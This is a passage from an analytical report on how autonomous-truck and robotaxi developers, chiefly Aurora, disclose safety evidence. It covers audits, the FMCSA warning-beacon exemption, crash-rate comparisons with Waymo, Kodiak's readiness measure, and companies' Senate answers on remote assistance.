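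Aurora's summary of the audit result grew more flattering over time. In the press release, TÜV SÜD's Bijoy Bhaskaran said that Aurora had implemented the guidance consistently. In the 2025 report, Aurora wrote that the auditors had found it "goes above and beyond industry guidance". Neither document lists any weaknesses, although two months of interviews and document checks would normally find a few.

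The Edge Case review tells outsiders more of what they need to know because it examined evidence for the claims. Edge Case chose which claims to examine, so Aurora could not steer the review toward the strongest ones, but Edge Case did not announce how many it sampled. If 10 of 500 claims had poor evidence, a random sample of 50 would miss all 10 about 35% of the time. Its press release nevertheless refers to the Aurora Driver's "readiness for America's highways", a broader conclusion than a partial review of the evidence can support.

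Urmson also sits on Edge Case's board of directors. Edge Case disclosed this and said he has no part in selecting projects or influencing reports. The disclosure is to its credit, but a reviewer with no such tie would have been more convincing. The review also began in early 2026, well after Aurora had launched. In the 2025 report, Aurora cites no outside review of the driverless safety case it was about to close.

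### The launch and the observer

On May 1, 2025, Aurora announced that it had closed that safety case and begun driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston. By its own judgment, it had therefore kept its 2022 pledge.

About two weeks later, Urmson announced that a person would again sit in the driver's seat. PACCAR, which makes the Peterbilt trucks Aurora was using, had requested this because its vehicle contained certain prototype parts. Urmson wrote that the person would only observe, not drive, and that Aurora did not consider an observer necessary for safety.

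PACCAR may have asked for someone in the driver's seat only out of caution about its liability, but the request concerned the same truck whose safety case Aurora had just closed. In the 2025 report, Aurora describes its base vehicles as already certified to federal standards and does not mention prototype parts, so a reader would not have expected the manufacturer to make this request.

Aurora continued to call these trips driverless because the software did all the driving. The term is defensible, but it means that "driverless miles" include miles with a person behind the wheel. Anyone using the mileage as evidence would need to know how many miles were driven with an empty cab and whether an observer ever intervened.

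Aurora planned to end the arrangement by switching to trucks from another manufacturer, International, which it intended to run without an observer from the second quarter of 2026. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reported in July that Aurora was rolling out its second-generation trucks with International. Their hardware costs less, and Aurora designed it to last a million miles. PACCAR's request concerned parts in its own vehicle, so it gives no reason to put an observer in International's trucks.

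### Crashes and mileage

Aurora has published little data about its crashes. In the 2025 report, Aurora says it sends crash data to federal and state regulators, as NHTSA's Standing General Order requires, but it gives no totals. In early 2026, it told investors that the Aurora Driver had covered 250,000 driverless miles by January without a collision "attributed" to the system. This wording leaves out any crash that Aurora considers another driver's fault.

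Aurora's record gives no cause for alarm, but it is too short to show a better crash rate than the national average. Showing that would take 1.8 million miles even with no crashes of any kind, and Aurora had reached 440,000 by June 2026. Human drivers with an average crash rate would have about a 48% chance of covering that distance without a crash, and a higher chance if only crashes that were their fault counted.

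### Warning beacons instead of triangles

When a truck stops on the shoulder, federal rules require the driver to set out three reflective triangles, or at least six flares, within ten minutes to warn approaching traffic. A truck with nobody on board cannot do this, so Aurora wants to use flashing amber lights mounted high on each side of the cab.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucking, initially rejected a joint request from Aurora and Waymo in December 2024 (FMCSA, 2024). Three months later, Aurora wrote in its safety report that flashing amber lights would warn traffic when a truck stopped on the shoulder, but did not mention the rule or the refusal. This is a serious omission from a document that is supposed to cover compliance with federal law.

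FMCSA then allowed the beacons under temporary waivers, the first running from October 10, 2025 to January 9, 2026. FMCSA's *Letter to Aurora Operations, Inc* (2025) limited operations mainly to interstate highways. Aurora applied for a five-year exemption in 2026, and FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) summarizes the company's evidence. During the first waiver, 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles, with the beacons on for a total of nearly 10 hours. Aurora reported no malfunctions and no collisions involving a truck that had stopped with its beacons on.

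The beacons matter only when a truck has stopped, so the time spent stopped is more relevant than the mileage. Ten hours without a collision is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one collision every 3.3 hours. The true rate is surely far lower, but a trial of this size could show only that the lights work reliably, not that they prevent crashes as well as triangles do. At least half the miles must have come from trips that Aurora does not count as driverless, because its driverless total since launch had reached only about 250,000 miles by January.

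Aurora also submitted two 2022 studies, one of its own and one that Waymo sponsored at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. It argued that triangles can blow away or fall over, and that with beacons, nobody has to walk into traffic to place triangles. The second argument is strong for any truck, and Aurora suggested that FMCSA consider extending the exemption to trucks with human drivers.

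The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their vehicles, replied that the evidence did not cover enough kinds of weather, lighting and road. *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) reports that other groups worried about curves, hills and trailers that might block the lights. Curves and hills seem the most serious problem, because a light on the cab stays with the truck, while a driver can place a triangle where traffic will see it before the bend.

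FMCSA granted the exemption anyway, from October 7, 2026 to October 7, 2031. It concluded from the studies and test data that the beacons, under new conditions, would be at least as safe as triangles. Cruz reports that the beacons must come on within five minutes and have redundant power, and that the trucks may not carry passengers or hazardous materials. Other companies with equivalent trucks can use the exemption if they notify FMCSA and meet its conditions.

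The exemption also requires Aurora to file annual reports and to notify FMCSA within five days of certain crashes in which the beacons were on or should have been. These duties are binding, unlike anything in a VSSA, but they are narrow. Aurora would not have to report a collision at 65 mph under the exemption unless it involved a stop that called for the beacons, so FMCSA's statement in April 2026 that nobody had reported a crash under the waivers does not mean that Aurora's trucks had no crashes.

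### Operations that have outgrown the report

In February 2026, Aurora still called the 2025 edition its most recent safety report. By then, the company had added driverless runs at night and a route between Fort Worth and El Paso, and it was preparing to drive without an operator in rain. It was also extending service to Phoenix, about 1,000 miles from Fort Worth. A human driver could not legally cover that distance in one shift, since federal rules allow at most 11 hours of driving.

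The 2025 report discusses some of this in advance, including driverless operation in bad weather, but readers cannot learn from it how Aurora decided that the trucks were ready. The new trucks from International are a bigger gap. Aurora says each new vehicle platform needs its own safety case, so the one it closed for the 2025 launch does not cover them.

Lockridge (2026), in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, reported in August that Aurora was among the first companies approved to test heavy trucks in California, while the Teamsters union sued the state over its new regulations. Aurora's 2025 report lists only Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. NHTSA's point that states consult a VSSA before issuing permits is less reassuring if the VSSA describes neither the state nor the current truck.

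Aurora told FMCSA that it had 109 heavy trucks and expected to have more than 200 by the end of 2026. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reported that Roush, an engineering and manufacturing company, aimed to reach a production rate of 1,000 Aurora-equipped trucks a year by then.

Customers will own some of these trucks. Hirschbach, an Iowa trucking company, has signed a memorandum of understanding to acquire 500, with deliveries from 2027. Aurora anticipated such operations in its 2022 safety case, which had about 550 claims. But the safety management system in the 2025 report is Aurora's own, and Aurora's chief executive is accountable for safety. Aurora has not yet explained in a VSSA how it would divide that responsibility with a customer that runs the trucks itself.

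## What Waymo, Kodiak and other developers disclose

The table below compares Aurora's disclosures with those of three other developers. Waymo runs the largest fleet of driverless taxis, Kodiak AI develops self-driving trucks, and Motional, which is backed by Hyundai, develops robotaxis.

| | Aurora | Waymo | Kodiak | Motional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash rates against a human baseline | None | Yes, by severity | An internal estimate, with no rates in its account of the method | None |
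| Threshold for launch | A complete safety case | Internal criteria for 12 methods, values not given | A complete safety case, with progress given as a percentage | Approval of a safety case by its review board |
| Outside review | Audit of the SMS, review of part of the safety case | Audits of the safety case program and of remote assistance | A driving score from a vendor | "Independent assessments", not named |
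| Updates | Four VSSAs from 2019 to 2025 | Crash data about every quarter | VSSAs in 2020 and 2026, readiness figure every few months | New VSSA in 2026 |
| Remote assistance | Sites and shifts | Sites, shifts, delay, staff on duty | Not among the seven companies that answered the Senate | Site, length of training, one type of request |

### Waymo's crash comparisons

Waymo's best evidence is the crash results it now publishes on a web page, not its VSSA. Waymo updates them on the same schedule as its crash reports to NHTSA. In June 2026, the page covered 220 million miles (Waymo, 2026), and the next update added about 50 million more. One edition of the VSSA is dated September 2020 (Waymo, 2020), the same year Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public, so that edition predates nearly all of the company's driverless driving.

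Through June 2026, Waymo had driven about 271 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, most of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, than average human drivers would have over the same distance. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) also gives an 82% reduction in injury crashes. Waymo's figures include crashes that other drivers caused, whereas Aurora tells investors only about collisions "attributed" to its system.

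The 95% reduction is based on very few crashes. Waymo says it amounts to 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. At 95% confidence, a count of three is consistent with a long-run average of up to 8.8 crashes over that distance. If the human benchmark is right, the true reduction could be as low as 85%.

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues built the human benchmark from state mileage figures and police-reported crashes. They sorted crashes into 11 types and matched the benchmark to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations. Without this matching, the study would compare city taxis with vehicles such as pickup trucks on country roads.

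Waymo did this analysis itself. The best independent check is IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which uses the crash reports that developers sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, such as those in which the automation was off. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Of the crashes in that 22%, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which drove about 50 million miles.

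By this count, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same cities, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own 82%, so favorable definitions probably do not explain the company's result. But IIHS had to rely on Waymo for both the mileage and the crash reports, so it checked the analysis more than the data.

Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

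As another check, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re analyzed insurance claims from the first 25 million driverless miles. They estimated 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims, according to Peña's (2026) *Written Testimony* to a Senate committee. Swiss Re knows insurance better than Waymo does, but it worked as Waymo's partner.

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) cautioned that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance and that catastrophic crashes are rare. Both points matter for a trucking company. An earlier version of Waymo's web page used human benchmarks for surface streets, which cannot show how well an automated vehicle drives on a freeway.

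According to Fortune, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

A crash rate does not measure this kind of failure. A car that drives into a closed work zone and hits nothing adds miles without adding a crash, which slightly lowers the rate. Cars that run the same software can also repeat a mistake before the company corrects it. Aurora's trucks drive through highway work zones, so a count of such incidents would be useful alongside crash data.

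Waymo is less open about how it decides to launch. Peña, its chief safety officer, described 12 methods, including simulation and risk management, each with its own acceptance criteria. The leads of each method report to a steering committee, which makes a recommendation to a board of three executives. Peña did not give the value of any criterion, so outsiders cannot tell how safe a system must be to pass. TÜV SÜD, which also audited Aurora, confirmed that Waymo's safety case program follows AVSC guidance and the ISO 15026 standard. Both audits examined procedures, so the crash data are stronger evidence that Waymo's cars are safe.

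### Why Aurora has no comparable figure

The same kind of comparison from Aurora would mean little so far because its trucks have driven too few driverless miles. Waymo's benchmark implies that an average driver on its streets has one crash with a serious injury or worse about every 4.7 million miles. Aurora had driven 440,000 driverless miles as of June 2026, less than a tenth of that distance. IIHS's result for Austin shows how unreliable such comparisons are at low mileage.

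Aurora would also need a benchmark for heavy trucks on the same interstates, a count of all crashes regardless of fault, and separate mileage for trips with an observer in the driver's seat. Only the benchmark requires research, since Aurora could publish the crash counts and mileage every quarter. Outsiders could do the comparison once the fleet had driven far enough. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company in its study had volunteered its driverless mileage.

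### Kodiak's two reports and its readiness measure

Kodiak had 10 trucks when it published its first VSSA, a 49-page document, on June 11, 2020, according to Transport Topics. In *Kodiak AI's 2020 Safety Report*, chief executive Don Burnette (2020) promised to avoid "marketing speak" and to explain how the company would prove "mathematically and in plain English" that its trucks were safe without a driver. Burnette also said that Kodiak would not deploy the system until the company could "comprehensively demonstrate" that the system was safer than an average human truck driver, according to FreightWaves' *Kodiak Robotics releases safety report on self-driving technology*. This promise is more demanding than Aurora's pledge to complete a safety case because it commits Kodiak to a comparison with human drivers.

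Kodiak published the next edition of its VSSA on December 1, 2026. CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026), a Chinese financial news summary, describes it as the first update since 2020. By then Kodiak had spent two years running driverless trucks for Atlas Energy Solutions in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region. Throughout that time, its public VSSA dated from when every Kodiak truck had a safety driver.

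Kodiak timed the new edition better. By the end of 2026, it planned to start hauling freight for IKEA with nobody in the cab on Interstate 45, the highway where Aurora launched. In September, Kodiak's trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston run with an observer on board who did not take control, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026).

CFi.CN reports that 37 customer trucks in the Permian Basin had worked about 58,000 paid driverless hours by the end of September. Comparing that figure with a crash rate per mile would require knowing how far the trucks drove. The trucks also drove at low speed, so the hours are weak evidence of how safe a loaded truck would be at 65 mph.

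Kodiak's most distinctive disclosure is its Autonomy Readiness Measure (ARM), the percentage of claims and evidence in its driverless safety case that are "materially complete" (Kodiak AI, 2026). For the highway launch, the company reported 84% in February 2026, 86% through April, 91% in July and 93% at the end of August. CFi.CN gives 99% for the end of October and adds that Kodiak will launch only when the whole case is complete.

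Kodiak's regular figures are more informative than Aurora's statement in March 2025 that it was "on the verge of closing" its safety case, because they let investors and the public follow progress toward a stated condition. But the figures measure how much of the case is complete, not how much risk remains. Kodiak's definition does not mention weighting claims by risk. If a safety case had 500 claims and was 99% complete, the five unfinished claims could concern training records or emergency braking.

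Two companies could both reach 100% with very different crash rates, because each writes its own claims and decides how much evidence is enough. The measure rose nine points in the six months to August and then six points in two months, as the year-end target approached. Kodiak had said that the remaining work was mostly final verification and validation, and the jump would make sense if many tests finished together. A looser reading of "materially complete" would also explain it, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct.

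Kodiak has a second method that does estimate risk. Smith, in *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns*, describes a probabilistic risk assessment, a technique from aerospace and nuclear power, that breaks driving into scenarios and asks three things about each:

- how often the truck encounters the scenario (*x*);
- how likely a collision is when it does (*c*);
- how severe that collision would be (*s*, the share of collisions that reach a given severity).

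In simplified form, the expected rate of collisions of that severity is the sum of *x* × *c* × *s* over all scenarios. As an invented example, if a truck met a stalled vehicle in its lane once every 5,000 miles and hit one in every 100,000 of them, that scenario would contribute one collision per 500 million miles. The method can thus estimate a rate far too low to measure on the road.

Unlike Aurora's study of 29 fatal crashes, this method can include crashes that only a computer would cause. Kodiak looks for them with a tool called BreakPoint, which feeds realistic errors into the driving software in simulation and searches for those that lead to a collision. The tool showed that the software could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles in the Permian Basin setting. Smith estimates that the trucks would have had to drive tens of thousands of miles to encounter this once.

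The sum can still be too low if it omits a dangerous scenario or if the simulator is wrong. Smith answers that the model raises its risk estimate when evidence is missing, which is the right approach. Smith also writes that Kodiak compares its results with human baselines, but gives neither the results nor the baselines. This work is the mathematical part of what Burnette promised in 2020, and publishing a single estimate with its margin of error would do more to keep that promise than the readiness percentage does.

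Kodiak also advertises a driving score from Nauto, a company that sells safety technology to truck fleets. In *Kodiak's Self-Driving Trucks Achieve Top Score in Nauto Driver Safety Evaluation*, Kodiak AI announced that its system had tied for the highest score among more than 1,000 commercial fleets. Nauto combines driving events and behavior into one number using a proprietary method, so outsiders cannot recalculate the score. It may be a fair sign of smooth, attentive driving, but it does not measure how often the trucks crash.

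### Motional and Torc

Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) is closer to Aurora's reports than to Waymo's web page. Like Aurora's reports, it describes a safety case, a safety management system and a Safety Review Board. One of the safety case's main claims requires the car to drive at least as well as "a competent human driver", but Motional does not say how it measures that.

Motional's main result is more than two million autonomous miles "without an at-fault incident". Like Aurora's, this figure leaves out crashes blamed on others and does not separate the miles with a person behind the wheel. A record of no crashes at all would be impressive, because IIHS's figures imply that human drivers in the cities it studied have about four police-reportable crashes per million miles, or about eight over Motional's distance.

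Motional explains more clearly than Aurora why it tests on roads, which is to check whether the rate of unknown hazardous scenarios is "sufficiently low", but it gives neither the rate nor the limit. The report is also carelessly edited for a safety document. It refers readers to a "Section 6(c)" for technical details but has only four sections.

Torc Robotics, another truck developer, also organizes its VSSA around NHTSA's 12 elements. In *Torc Safety Report* (2024), Torc promises to develop trucks at scale "when, and only when it's safe to do so". Any developer could make that promise, and it commits Torc to very little without a definition of "safe".

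### What seven companies told the Senate about remote assistance

VSSAs are hard to compare because each company chooses what to include. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey made a better comparison possible by sending developers the same questions about the people who advise their vehicles remotely. Seven companies replied, including Aurora, whose answers are in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

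| Company | Where the staff work | Shift | Delay in the connection | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | 12 hours | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 7 hours 45 minutes | 100–140 milliseconds | No |
| Motional | Las Vegas | Not given | Not given | No |
| Nuro | United States | Not given | "A few hundred milliseconds" | No |
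| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | About 7.5 hours of active work | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | About 9 hours | Median of 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from abroad | No |
| Zoox | Several US centers | Not given | Not given | No |

Aurora's 12-hour shifts are the longest of the four shift lengths that companies disclosed. Its specialists do not drive, and they get breaks away from their desks, fatigue training and time off when they are too tired to work. Still, 12 hours is a long time to stay ready for an occasional request. Aurora tests specialists for drugs and alcohol at hiring and later if a manager has reasonable suspicion, while Waymo tests 45% of its agents at random every three months.

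Markey also asked how often vehicles request help and how many vehicles each person supports. No company gave either figure. Waymo called the ratio confidential but wrote that it has more than 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty at any time, which is roughly 43 vehicles per agent if the whole fleet is on the road. Aurora wrote only that the frequency of assistance "varies" and that it was confident in its procedures.

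The companies gave several reasons for withholding figures:

- **Competition.** Waymo argued that the frequency of requests would show rivals how its engineering was progressing. Tesla cited trade secrets, and Aurora called its operational details "highly sensitive".
- **Comparability.** May Mobility wrote that companies have no standard way to count sessions, so the numbers could mislead.
- **Security.** Nuro said that more detail could expose weaknesses or compromise privacy.
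- **Relevance.** Aurora and Zoox argued that delay matters little when the vehicle does all the driving and can stop safely without advice.

The last argument is the strongest, at least for avoiding collisions. If nobody answers an Aurora truck, it is supposed to make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. But a stopped truck has its own risks, so it matters how often trucks need help and how long they wait for it. May Mobility is right that the counts are not comparable today, but a shared definition would fix that. The competition argument is harder to dismiss, because the public could not learn how often the software gets stuck without rivals learning it too.

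Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason for not disclosing whether remote assistance has contributed to a crash. Motional said its remote assistance had not contributed to any crash or near miss. Asked the same question, Aurora repeated that its specialists only give advice, and did not say whether bad advice had ever contributed to a crash.

Motional also disclosed how often its remote sessions dealt with one common problem, without giving the total number of requests. In 2022, about 90% of the sessions helped cars around unusual stationary obstacles, and by early 2026 that share had fallen to about 6%. The drop suggests that the software learned to handle these obstacles, although the total number of requests may not have fallen. Aurora could publish a similar breakdown for its trucks without revealing how often they need help.
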